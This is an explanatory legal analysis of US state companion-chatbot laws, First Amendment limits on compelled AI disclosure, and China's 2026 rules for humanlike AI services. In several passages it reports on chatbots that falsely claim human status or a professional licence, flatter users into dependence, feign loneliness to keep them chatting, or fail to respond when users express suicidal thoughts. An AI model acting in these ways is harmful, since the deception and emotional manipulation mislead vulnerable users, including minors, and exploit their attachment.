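American companies can object that a compulsory notice violates the First Amendment, which generally protects people from being forced to speak as well as from being silenced. The main exception comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements. The Supreme Court allowed states to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in advertising if the requirement reasonably relates to preventing deception and is not unduly burdensome.

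A statement that a chatbot is a machine fits that description well. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Court struck down a rule that made professional fundraisers disclose how much of the money they collected had gone to charity, but it added that a state could require them to disclose that they were professionals. A bot notice is much closer to the disclosure the Court accepted. A law that made companies say their chatbots have no feelings would be more open to challenge, because researchers disagree about whether AI systems might have them, now or later.

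The objection is stronger outside commerce. The election provisions of California's law affect political speech, and in 1995 the Supreme Court upheld the right to distribute anonymous political leaflets. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed an early draft of the bill partly because people accused of being bots might have had to give up their anonymity to prove they were human. The final version reduced the problem by covering only people who intend to deceive.

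In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court rejected a rule that required unlicensed pregnancy centres to carry a notice in their advertisements, in as many as 13 languages, partly because so much compulsory text could drown out the centres' own message. A single line of disclosure at the start of a chat is a lighter burden, but a reminder that kept interrupting an interactive story would be easier to challenge, especially if the state had no evidence that it helped anyone.

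The same judgment also bears on bans on AI therapy, because the Court declined to treat professional speech as a category with less protection. A company could argue that therapy by chatbot consists entirely of speech. A state would answer that it is licensing the treatment of illness, and that the Court left states free to regulate professional conduct even when it involves speech.

States can more easily punish false claims to a licence. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, but most of the justices accepted that laws against fraud and against impersonating officials remained valid. Pennsylvania's case is therefore strongest on the licence number that Emilie gave to a man who had just described his symptoms. It would be weaker if the number had appeared in a story that both sides plainly understood as fiction.

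## US state laws on companion chatbots

Companion chatbot laws deal with the relationship a chatbot offers, whereas laws on disclosure and professional titles deal with what it claims to be. A chatbot's humanlike behaviour therefore usually decides whether a companion chatbot law applies. The Washington State Legislature explained its reasons in *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), finding that these chatbots are "uniquely capable of imitating empathy, affection, or intimacy" and that, for minors, they may blur the distinction between human and artificial interaction.

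Twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026. New York, California, Washington and Oregon wrote humanlikeness into their legal definitions in different ways.

### What makes a chatbot a companion

New York's 2025 law covers an "AI companion", meaning a system designed to simulate a sustained human or humanlike relationship. According to the New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025), it must do so by:

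- remembering past conversations and the user's preferences to personalise the interaction;
- asking unprompted questions about emotions that go beyond a direct response to the user; and
- sustaining an ongoing dialogue about the user's personal life.

A chatbot that lacks any one of these conditions falls outside the law, even if it speaks affectionately. It can meet the condition about questions without messaging the user first. For example, if someone complains about work and the chatbot replies with sympathy and then asks "Are you still feeling lonely?", that question arguably goes beyond a direct response.

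The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) adopts this test with small changes. It refers to a "platonic, intimate or romantic relationship or companionship" and requires the same three behaviours.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as one that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and can meet the user's social needs, "including by" showing humanlike features and being able to keep up a relationship over several conversations. The definition doesn't mention memory or unprompted questions. The phrase "including by" can be read in two ways. *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025), from the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection think tank, treats the humanlike features and the lasting relationship as separate requirements. But the phrase could also introduce two examples of how a chatbot might meet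 social needs, in which case a chatbot might qualify without having both.

Washington borrowed California's definition of a companion chatbot but dropped the part about social needs. Its law covers a chatbot that gives humanlike replies and can sustain a relationship across multiple interactions, so an operator cannot avoid coverage by arguing that its tutor or fitness coach meets no social need. But the ability to sustain a relationship is clearly a requirement in Washington, while in California it may be only an example of how a chatbot meets social needs.

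Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, calls the California and Washington definitions capability-based and Oregon's behaviour-based. Oregon and New York cover systems "designed to simulate" a relationship, so a developer could argue that it never designed its model to do that, even if the model sounds like a friend. That argument would probably fail in California and Washington, where the definitions depend on what the chatbot can do.

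All four laws exempt some systems:

| Type of system | New York (2025) | California | Washington | Oregon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Exempt if that is its sole use | Exempt if that is its only use | Exempt if that is its only use, unless it sustains a relationship and is likely to elicit emotion | Exempt if that is its sole purpose |
| Productivity or research | Exempt if primarily designed and marketed for it | Same as customer service | Same as customer service | Same as customer service |
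| Game character | No exemption | Exempt if it can discuss only the game | Same as California | Similar to California |
| Voice-activated speaker | No exemption | Exempt if it neither sustains a relationship nor is likely to elicit emotion | Same as California | Exempt |
| Teaching tool | No exemption | No exemption | Exempt if tied to a curriculum and without open-ended companionship | Exempt if that is its sole purpose |

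New York does not exempt games or speakers, but this matters little because few of them would meet its three-part test. Washington's condition on its customer service exemption could matter more. An airline chatbot that remembered a bereaved customer's earlier visits and consoled them might lose its exemption in Washington but would keep it in Oregon. Washington's exemption for speakers has little effect, because a speaker that cannot sustain a relationship is not a companion chatbot in the first place. The exemption helps only a device that could sustain a relationship but doesn't.

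### What operators must do

Once a chatbot is covered, its operator must give notices, prepare for users who mention suicide and, in most states, treat minors differently.

| | New York (2025) | California | Washington | Oregon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 5 November 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Notice to adults that it is AI | At the start and every 3 hours | If a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it human | At the start and every 3 hours | If a reasonable person would think it human |
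| Notice to minors | Same as adults | Every 3 hours, with a reminder to take a break | At the start and every hour | Every 3 hours, with a reminder to take a break |
| When the rules for minors apply | No separate rules | Operator knows the user is a minor | Operator knows, or the chatbot is directed to minors | Operator knows or has reason to believe |

New York requires the notice at the start of an interaction no more than once a day, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025). Washington also requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to be human, including when someone asks whether it is.

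In California and Oregon, a chatbot's abilities or behaviour determine whether it counts as a companion, and users' likely beliefs about whether it is human determine whether adults must get a notice. An app that openly advertises artificial girlfriends would be covered by the suicide rules but might not have to notify adults, since no reasonable customer would think the girlfriend was human. The lack of a notice may matter little, given the doubts about whether reminders weaken attachment.

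Oregon's and California's standards for minors give operators different incentives. Oregon's standard is met when an operator has reason to believe a user is a minor, for example because she complains about eighth-grade homework every evening. California requires knowledge, so an operator that never asks about age may be better off there. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the meaning of "know" may depend on AB 1043, a separate California law on establishing users' ages.

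All four states require operators to have a protocol for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and to refer them to a crisis service. Washington's protocol must also cover eating disorders. Oregon's law goes furthest, because operators must use clinical best practice to decide what the chatbot does when a user keeps expressing such thoughts after a referral. Adam Raine's parents describe this situation in their lawsuit against OpenAI. Under a protocol that required only referrals, every referral the company cites in its defence would count as a success. However, Gluck points out that Oregon's law does not define the "additional intervention" it requires.

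These protocols reduce privacy. To notice that a user is suicidal, an operator may have to analyse private conversations and keep sensitive information about users' mental health.

Three of the laws also require operators to report how often they refer users to crisis services. California's operators must report yearly to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention from 1 July 2027, Oregon's must post a report by 31 December each year, and Washington's must give the previous year's number on their websites and in their apps. The figures will be hard to compare because a high number could mean a chatbot attracts troubled users or that it detects them well.

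The laws differ most on emotional manipulation of minors. California's 2025 law requires operators to take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions, but does not prohibit a chatbot from telling a 13-year-old that it loves her. Washington's law requires reasonable measures against techniques that draw a minor into an emotional relationship or prolong one. Its examples include excessive praise, imitating a romantic partner, feigning loneliness when the user wants to leave, encouraging the user to keep secrets from parents, and asking for purchases to keep the relationship going.

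Oregon has similar rules on feigned distress and also bars rewards meant to maximise the time a minor spends on the app. Operators must prevent statements that would lead a reasonable person to believe they are talking to "another natural person", including statements that "simulate emotional dependence on the user". A chatbot that wrote "I'm only a program, but I'd be lost without you" would simulate dependence without misleading anyone about what it is. A court could read the clause as banning such statements outright or only when they make the chatbot seem human. The broader reading would protect children better, since many users become attached to systems they know are machines.

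Enforcement also varies. New York's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 per day for a violation, and the money goes to a suicide prevention fund (New York State Senate's *Section 1703 Enforcement* (2025)). In California and Oregon, an injured person can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees. Washington treats a breach as an unfair or deceptive practice, so its attorney general and consumers can sue, but Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists only actual damages for consumers.

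The statute does not settle how to count violations when awarding damages "per violation", which could greatly change how much a user can claim. Suppose a Californian operator knows that a user is 15 but never reminds her to take a break, and she talks to its chatbot for four hours without stopping on each of 60 days. She should have received one reminder a day. If every missed reminder is a violation, she could claim $60,000, provided she can show that the violations injured her. If the missing feature is a single violation, she could claim $1,000 or her actual losses.

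An operator that follows these rules can still lose an injury lawsuit. California's law adds to existing duties, so a family could also bring the kind of product liability and negligence claims that Megan Garcia brought in Florida. Breaking the rules may weaken an operator's defense against such claims, because American courts often treat the breach of a safety statute as evidence of negligence.

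### Twelve states and several definitions

The count of 12 comes from *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). On 1 September 2026, the laws of New York, California and Hawaii were in effect, and those of Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington were due to start in 2027. The main additions that autumn came from New York and California, which were already counted, so the total appears to have stayed at 12 into December. Gluck and Fryc's (2026) tracker listed enacted chatbot laws in 15 states in late August, under a wider definition that included Maine's general disclosure law and Utah's rules on mental health chatbots.

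Many more bills have failed or are still pending. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states during the year. The organisation's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) reports that 53% of the bills it was following in March came from Democrats and 46% from Republicans. Arizona's governor, Katie Hobbs, vetoed a chatbot bill in June.

The state laws increasingly impose similar duties, but their definitions of the chatbots they cover are diverging. All 12 require operators to disclose that users are talking to AI and to have a suicide protocol. With New York's second law, only Rhode Island's lacks stronger duties for minors. Tobey and colleagues find that most of the laws cover only chatbots that show humanlike features and sustain relationships, but that Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that "simulates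 human conversation and interaction". Hawaii's law is the only one without an exception for business chatbots.

Nebraska's Conversational Artificial Intelligence Safety Act began as LB 1185. Legislators moved it into LB 525, a bill that also deals with farmers' data (LegiScan's *NE LB525* (2026)), and the governor approved it on 14 April 2026 (Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 525* (2026)). It takes effect on 1 July 2027, the same day as a very similar law in Idaho (Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026)). According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, a conversational AI service must disclose that it is AI and must not present itself as designed to provide professional mental health care. Because the law covers services that simulate conversation, as almost every chatbot does, a developer gains little by making its chatbot less like a friend.

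Technology companies have helped write these laws and have tried to get some key products exempted, according to McQue's *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (2026). A Google representative testified for the Nebraska bill, and the committee's record lists no opponents (Nebraska Legislature's *LB1185* (2026)). Google may have supported the bill despite its broad definition because the bill, as introduced, gave enforcement to the attorney general. A company may prefer a broad law with modest duties and a single enforcer to a narrow one that lets every injured user sue, though this is a guess about Google's motives.

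New York's second law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, combines a broad definition with strict duties. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) covers any generative AI system with a natural language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". The system need not seem human at all. Humanlikeness appears instead among the 12 "unsafe" features that operators may not offer to minors. They include output that:

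- suggests the chatbot is human, is alive or feels human emotions, even as a fictional character;
- implies a personal or professional relationship with the user;
- presents something as the chatbot's own opinion;
- flatters the user; or
- draws on personal matters that the user mentioned more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session.

Read literally, these rules apply to much more than companion apps. They would bar a homework assistant from telling a teenager which of two novels it preferred, or from remembering that she was anxious about last week's exam. A research or technical assistant is exempt only if it cannot respond on other topics.

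This law allows operators to offer the listed features only to users whose age they have checked, so an operator that does no checks must remove the features for everyone. Operators must offer more than one way to prove age, including one that does not rely on official identification or that preserves the user's anonymity. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data. Courts can also hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they arranged their structure to avoid paying.

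Most of the 12 features consist of words, so the law is more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than a rule about age checks or reminders would be. The state would probably argue that it has a strong interest in protecting children and that adults who prove their age lose nothing. The ban on opinions may be the weakest part, since a chatbot's view of a novel has little to do with the harms that prompted the law.

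### Whether the definitions are too broad

Before California's law passed, the law firm Crowell & Moring warned in *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* that the bill's definition of a companion chatbot might cover website chatbots and virtual assistants. Another firm, Bass, Berry & Sims, reads the law as exempting bots built for single transactions, but says a chatbot's purpose otherwise does not determine whether it is a companion. Gluck thinks the definitions in California's and Washington's laws may cover tutoring bots and general assistants.

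The text of California's law supports the view that it covers general assistants such as ChatGPT. It exempts a bot used "only" for productivity, research or similar tasks, while people use these assistants for loneliness as well as for emails and homework. The remaining question is whether such an assistant can meet social needs. It probably can, since even the leading models of 2024 became more humanlike when a simulated user wanted friendship. The best defence would be that the assistant cannot sustain a relationship because it forgets each conversation, but that defence gets weaker as companies add memory. New York's 2025 law is easier for assistants to avoid because it exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help.

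States have good reason to cover general assistants in companion chatbot laws. The California lawsuits over suicides and delusions concern ChatGPT, which OpenAI did not sell as a companion, so a law limited to products sold for companionship would not have covered those cases. A definition based on purpose would also let a company avoid the rules by describing its product differently.

In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, Ambrose (2026) argues that states are copying ineffective ideas from social media regulation, such as age verification and blanket bans. Ambrose prefers transparency, targeted safeguards and tools for parents, and expects a patchwork of state laws to complicate compliance without protecting children much. Critics also worry about what children would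 lose under these laws, and there is some evidence that companions help people. The Future of Privacy Forum cites a Stanford study in which 3% of young adults using a companion credited it with temporarily halting suicidal thoughts. These were the users' own accounts, so they do not show what would have happened without the chatbot.

A broad definition of a companion chatbot matters much more when it triggers a ban than when it triggers duties a large developer can afford. In California, an assistant that counts as a companion chatbot needs a suicide protocol, some notices and safeguards for known minors. In 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have kept companion chatbots from minors unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm and other dangerous behaviour. He feared that the bill could "unintentionally lead to a total ban", since nobody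 can guarantee that a language model will never produce a given sentence.

Connecticut has since adopted a similar rule. According to Tobey and colleagues, its law forbids offering a companion bot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the bot "is capable of" listed harmful interactions. Newsom's objection applies to this law too, although a court might read "reasonably foreseeable" as excusing rare failures that careful testing would not have revealed. California took a different approach in September 2026, when Newsom signed legislation that requires developers to assess the risks to children, show how they tried to remove them, and submit to an independent audit (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Auditors can distinguish a chatbot that fails once in a million conversations from one that fails every day, which is hard to do under a rule about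 capability.

### Congress and the states

The GUARD Act, a federal bill introduced in 2025, would require chatbots to disclose that they are AI and ban AI companions for minors. It has not become law, and it was not on Gluck and Fryc's late-August list of federal chatbot bills that had advanced. The list consisted of the KIDS Act, which the House had passed, and the CHATBOT Act and the Youth AI Privacy Act, which had cleared a committee. According to the list, the KIDS Act would require a notice every three hours that the chatbot is not human, as New York already does.

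In December 2025 President Donald Trump issued an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, on the grounds that they burden interstate commerce or violate the First Amendment. The order also threatened to withhold federal money from states with onerous AI rules. Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* explains that the order cannot override, or pre-empt, state laws as an act of Congress can, so the task force would have to persuade a judge. The federal legislation that the order proposes would not pre-empt state laws that protect children, which suggests that the companion chatbot laws are not its main target.

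Congress could override these state laws. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Senate negotiators were working in September 2026 on a draft that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. The effect on companion chatbots would depend on which state laws the final text displaced. A clause limited to laws on developing powerful models might leave the chatbot laws in place, but one that covered every state rule on AI would remove the notices, the suicide protocols and New York's list of banned features unless Congress replaced them.

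## China's rules for anthropomorphic AI services

China has one national set of rules for humanlike chatbots, the Interim Measures for the Administration of Artificial Intelligence Anthropomorphic Interaction Services. Five agencies led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued the Measures on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. A service can fall under them for offering humanlike emotional interaction, even if it deceives nobody and gives no medical advice.

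### How the definition changed

The Cyberspace Administration of China first published a draft of the rules in December 2025 (*国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知*, 2025). The draft covered any AI product or service that simulates human personality traits, ways of thinking and communication styles, and interacts emotionally with people. Singer and Sheehan (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, warned in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* that this could describe nearly every public chatbot, because most of them sound human and respond to feelings when a user raises them.

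The final text is narrower because the emotional interaction must now be sustained, according to *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a translation of all 32 articles by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa. Article 2 gives care, companionship and support as examples. It excludes customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research if they involve no sustained emotional interaction.

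That condition makes the exclusion weaker than it looks. The exclusion does not cover a tutoring app that consoles a pupil every evening, and one that never does so would not have met the definition anyway. The list mainly assures companies that giving a help desk a name and a friendly tone does not make it a companion. Unlike New York's 2025 law, the definition does not require memory or unprompted questions, and it does not depend on whether users think they are talking to a human.

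The agencies also changed several duties between the draft, as Singer and Sheehan describe it, and the final text:

| | Draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Training on users' chats | Each user's consent | Separate consent for sensitive personal information only |
| User talks of self-harm | A human takes over the chat, and the provider alerts the emergency contact | The provider intervenes and alerts the guardian or emergency contact |
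| Minors | Guardian's permission for "emotional companionship" | No virtual partners or relatives; guardian's consent for other covered services under 14 |
| Older people | No imitation of their relatives | Guidance, risk warnings and prompt help |

### What providers must do

Article 18 requires providers to tell every user that they are dealing with AI. Unlike Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, it makes no exception for cases where this is obvious. After every two hours of continuous use, providers must also remind users to watch the time. Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* describes this reminder as being for users who seem addicted, but Article 18 applies it to everyone. Providers must give users who show signs of excessive dependence a further notice, such as a pop-up, that AI generated the conversation.

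Other provisions deal with dependence more directly, and they protect adults as well as children. A provider may not flatter users so much that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer, or manipulate their emotions to push them into unreasonable decisions. It may not make replacing social contact a goal of the service. When a user asks to leave, by a button, a voice command or a keyword, the service must stop promptly, so a companion may not reply "Stay a little longer, I'll be lonely."

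Article 13 sets out two levels of response to distress. If a user shows extreme emotions, the system must produce calming replies and encourage the user to seek help. If a user faces or has suffered a major financial loss, or clearly shows an intention to self-harm, the provider must step in to help and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Providers must therefore ask users for such a contact, along with their age, when they register.

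The final text no longer requires a human to take over the chat. Singer and Sheehan report that the scholar Jeremy Daum thought a stranger suddenly appearing in a conversation the user believed was private could make things worse. Calling a relative carries a similar risk, because users who know an app may do this might confide less in it or give a false number.

Minors may not have a virtual relative, virtual partner or similar intimate relationship with a chatbot, even with parental consent. For other covered services, only children under 14 need a guardian's consent, so a 15-year-old could use a companion that acts as a mentor without it. It is unclear whether a virtual best friend would count as an intimate relationship. Providers must take effective measures to identify minors and switch them to a special mode with reminders and time limits. Guardians must be able to receive safety alerts,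 see an overview of the child's use, block particular characters and limit spending.

Protection for older people is much lighter. The draft banned services from imitating older users' relatives, which would have stopped an older widow from talking to a chatbot modelled on her dead son. The final text allows this, but the provider must warn her prominently of the risks and respond to her requests for help.

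Providers must encrypt conversation data, control access to it and let users copy or delete their chat records. They need the user's clear consent to pass the data to third parties, unless a law provides otherwise. Singer and Sheehan had expected the CAC to soften the draft's rule on training, because almost all Chinese AI companies train their models on users' conversations. The narrower rule could still burden companion apps in particular, because people tell companions a lot about their health, for example, and Chinese law treats medical information as sensitive.

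### Assessments, supervision and fines

A provider must carry out a security assessment and send the report to the provincial internet regulator when it launches a humanlike service or adds such a feature to an existing one. It must do so again when new technology significantly changes the service, when the service may endanger national security or the public interest, or when it reaches either one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Small companies below these thresholds still need the assessment at launch.

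The assessment covers the provider's safeguards, training data, crisis detection and handling, users' ages and time spent on the service, and complaints. Provincial regulators review the reports every year and can inspect companies on site. App stores must check that a humanlike app has completed its assessment and filing, and must refuse, suspend or remove apps that break the rules. App store enforcement may be the most effective control on small developers, who depend on the stores to reach users.

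Article 3 provides for "tolerant and prudent" supervision that varies by category and grade, but the Measures do not set out the grades. In a report published the day the rules took effect, Fan Kefeng of the China Electronics Standardization Institute said regulators still needed to refine their supervision and write supporting standards (Guo, 2026, *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行*).

Where another law already provides a penalty, the agencies apply that law. Otherwise they can issue a warning, order the provider to correct the problem and make it stop registering new users. If the provider refuses or the case is serious, they can shut the service down and fine the provider 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The fine rises to between 100,000 and 200,000 yuan if the violation harmed someone's life or health. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts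 the maximum at about $30,000, which is trivial for a company the size of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, so the power to close a service is the greater threat. The Measures do not give injured users a new right to sue for damages.

### Why the government acted

On the day the agencies issued the Measures, a CAC official named the mental well-being of minors, data security and bias as concerns, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026). Dependence was the main theme when the Measures took effect. *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors. Over 60% had used AI, and more than 20% said they wanted to chat only with AI and not with other people. That is at least 1,700 children if the share refers to everyone surveyed, but it could be little more than 1,000 if it refers only to those who had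 used AI. The survey also cannot show whether AI made these children withdraw or whether withdrawn children turned to AI.

China already limits the time minors may spend on video games, and Singer and Sheehan see the draft as the first use of that approach on AI. They note that Chinese policy discussions often mention Megan Garcia's Florida lawsuit over Character.AI, although China had seen no such highly publicised case. In ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026), Yolanda Ma, an AI governance expert, described a tradition of paternalistic rules that try to prevent problems before they occur. Some users suspect the government's motive is to get women to find real partners and have more children, though officials have not given the birth rate as a reason.

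The Measures restrict companies' freedom to profit from the attachment that companion applications create, but the government still supports humanlike AI. Article 6 encourages providers to expand into childcare and companionship for older people. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (Dong and Wang, 2026), an article in a Chinese university journal, quotes a 2025 policy from China's cabinet that calls for faster development of companion applications.

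### Companions only, or most chatbots

The final definition clearly covers an app that sells virtual boyfriends and excludes a program that only answers questions about train times. General assistants are harder to place. Someone with no interest in role-play might talk to a plain assistant about a divorce every night for a month and get sympathetic replies. These conversations are emotional and, in the ordinary sense, sustained. But the Measures do not specify whether "sustained" means one long conversation or a series of them, or whether the company must have intended the relationship.

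A technical standard might settle this. In China, regulators often write general duties into a regulation and leave the details to standards bodies. Before the final text appeared, TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, had asked for contributions to a standard on humanlike AI. One of its members, the legal scholar Hong Yanqing, proposed three criteria, which Singer and Sheehan summarise:

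- the system has an emotion recognition function that is switched on;
- the results of that function affect its replies; and
- it has a "structured empathetic style".

A conversation that met any two of the criteria would count as emotional interaction. A tutoring app that detected a pupil's frustration and gave easier exercises would qualify without expressing any warmth, though it might fall outside the Measures if the interaction was not sustained. An affectionate role-playing character without emotion recognition would meet only the third criterion and would not qualify. The test is also hard to apply to a language model, which responds to sadness in a user's words but has no separate function for this that anyone could switch off. If that response counted as emotion recognition, almost every chatbot would meet the first two criteria.

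Singer and Sheehan doubted that the CAC would impose such heavy duties on all chatbots, because this would make Chinese companies less competitive. The exclusions in the final text support their view. In Science and Technology Daily's *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线* (2026), Sang Jitao of Beijing Jiaotong University says the rules cover companion and role-playing programs but not programs that carry out tasks, though he says regulators still need to draw the line more clearly.

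Dong and Wang also want a clearer definition, with a general description followed by a list of examples. They criticise the Measures for not making clear whom they regulate, and propose different duties for direct and indirect providers. That would matter when one company supplies a model and another runs the character built on it. They would also consider users' mental state when deciding who needs special protection, which seems sensible, since a depressed 30-year-old may be at greater risk than a cheerful 70-year-old.

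### What companies changed

Large companies withdrew their companion features before anyone had clarified the definition. Tencent removed the companion service from its Yuanbao chatbot on 30 June. ByteDance then told users of Doubao, its general assistant, that customised characters would go offline on 15 July because of "product function adjustments". Alibaba planned to disable Qwen's humanlike and user-created characters on 10 July and its other agent functions on 15 July, according to *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026).

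These withdrawals went further than the definition required. *Chinese AI platforms to remove persona chatbots* (China Economic Review, 2026) reports that people had also used the characters for language learning and writing practice. Sang links the shutdowns to long-term memory and assigned roles, which together can make users feel that they are talking to a real person. The companies also hosted many user-made characters, and checking each one would have been expensive. Compliance may not have been the only reason. An industry observer quoted in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) suggested that the companies also wanted to spend less on features that made little money.

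ByteDance stayed in the companion business through Maoxiang, a separate app devoted to AI characters. It gave Doubao users three months to move their data there before deleting the data from Doubao on 15 October. This looks like an attempt to confine the strictest duties to Maoxiang and keep Doubao, the general assistant, outside the category of anthropomorphic services. Other companion apps reported an influx of users and began to require identity checks, according to Sixth Tone.

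A rule meant to protect people from emotional dependence distressed some users who were already dependent, because they lost a relationship that mattered to them. Li Linlin, 24, had exchanged about 700,000 words with an AI boyfriend over two years and told the Associated Press that she cried for days. Others uninstalled the apps in protest, or uploaded their chat histories elsewhere to try to recreate their companions. Article 20 requires providers to give notice before ending a service, but not to help users through the loss.

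Regulators had penalised companion apps before the Measures. In June 2025 Shanghai's internet regulator summoned the company behind Zhumengdao, a chat app, over vulgar content that harmed minors. Penalties reported since July 2026 were imposed for similar reasons. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) describes a national campaign that dealt with more than 2,400 websites and apps, including some that hosted sexually explicit AI characters. It attributes these penalties to the campaign, not the Measures, so they do not show how strictly regulators will apply the Measures' rules on dependence.

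The CAC has also begun to use the new category in its official records. It identified one of the 133 generative AI services that completed its filing procedure in September and October as a humanlike interaction service (Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026)). The number of new companion apps could be higher, because apps that use another provider's filed model register with a local regulator instead, and 224 apps and features did so in the same period.

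Some Chinese lawyers already want stronger rules. *完善拟人化互动服务的权利保障方案* (Legal Daily, 2026) argues that telling users they are talking to AI is not enough. It proposes requiring providers to also explain the service's limits and main charges, disclose that a chatbot offering psychological support has no professional qualifications, and give users separate controls over the features that strengthen attachment.

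## How design choices decide which rules apply

A company can change which rules apply to a chatbot without touching the language model behind it. Suppose one company builds a model and offers it to the public in the United States, the EU and China in four versions:

- An airline's customer service bot answers questions about flights and forgets each customer when the conversation ends.
- A general assistant, sold for work and study, remembers past conversations. It will discuss a divorce if the user mentions one, but it never raises such subjects first.
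- A companion called Nell remembers past conversations, chats about the user's life and sends messages such as "You seemed down yesterday. Are you feeling any better?"
- "Dr Nell" is the same companion, advertised as a licensed therapist.

| Does the rule apply? | Airline bot | Assistant | Nell | Dr Nell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's 2025 companion law | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| California's companion law | No | Probably | Yes | Yes |
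| Washington's companion law (from 1 January 2027) | No | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| China's Measures | No | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| EU duty to disclose that it is AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| US state bans on false professional claims | No | No | No | Yes |
| EU product liability (products released after 9 December 2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| US product liability | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled |

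Each of the two EU rows has the same entry for all four versions because neither rule depends on how human a chatbot seems. All four are software and are open to a public that includes children and people who have never used a chatbot. In the United States, the reasoning in *Garcia* would help a plaintiff most against Nell and Dr Nell, because the defects alleged in that case included human mannerisms.

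The assistant is the hardest to classify. New York's 2025 law excludes it for two separate reasons, its marketing and its lack of unprompted emotional questions. In California, whether the law covers it depends on what it can do. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill contrasted general models such as ChatGPT with apps like Replika, which are "explicitly marketed as companion chatbots". This suggests that legislators were thinking mainly of apps like Replika. But the definition they passed does not mention marketing, and courts usually give a statute's text more weight than its legislative history. New York's second law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will cover the assistant.

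The most rules apply to Dr Nell. Tennessee forbids the advertisement, while Illinois and Maine forbid the service itself unless a licensed professional provides it. In China, Article 31 of the Measures requires a humanlike service that provides health care to follow the health regulators' rules too.

### Changing one feature at a time

The table below shows what happens under the companion laws and China's Measures when the company changes only one feature.

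| Change | New York (2025) | California | Washington | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nell forgets each conversation | Yes → No | Yes → Unclear | Yes → Probably not | Yes → Unclear |
| Nell stops asking unprompted emotional questions | Yes → No | Still yes | Still yes | Still yes |
| Nell loses its name, face and voice | Still yes | Still yes | Still yes | Still yes |
| Advertisements call Nell a productivity coach | Probably still yes | Still yes | Still yes | Still yes |
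| The assistant starts asking unprompted emotional questions | No → Depends on its marketing | Still probably | Still probably | Unclear → Probably |
| The airline bot remembers customers and consoles them | Still no | Still no | No → Probably | No → Unclear |

Memory changes the most entries, because without it a chatbot can hardly sustain a relationship over several conversations. But it is unclear where one conversation ends. The New York State Senate's text of the 2025 law refers to "prior interactions or user sessions". If the company deleted Nell's long-term memory but let users keep a single chat open for six months, with every old message still available to the model, it could call that one session. The attorney general could call each evening's exchange an interaction. The attorney general's reading seems better, since the chatbot would be using old conversations to personalise new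 ones.

Of the three American laws in the table, only New York's depends on unprompted emotional questions. (In China, such questions could help bring the assistant under the Measures by making its conversations look more like sustained emotional interaction, but the Measures cover Nell either way.) Nell could remember a user's sick mother, profess love every night and still escape the 2025 law if it always waited for the user to bring up feelings. Language models learn from human conversation, where people often ask each other how they feel, so the company would have to train the habit out or filter the replies. A stray question might not bring Nell back under the law, because the definition covers systems "designed to" simulate a relationship by asking such questions.

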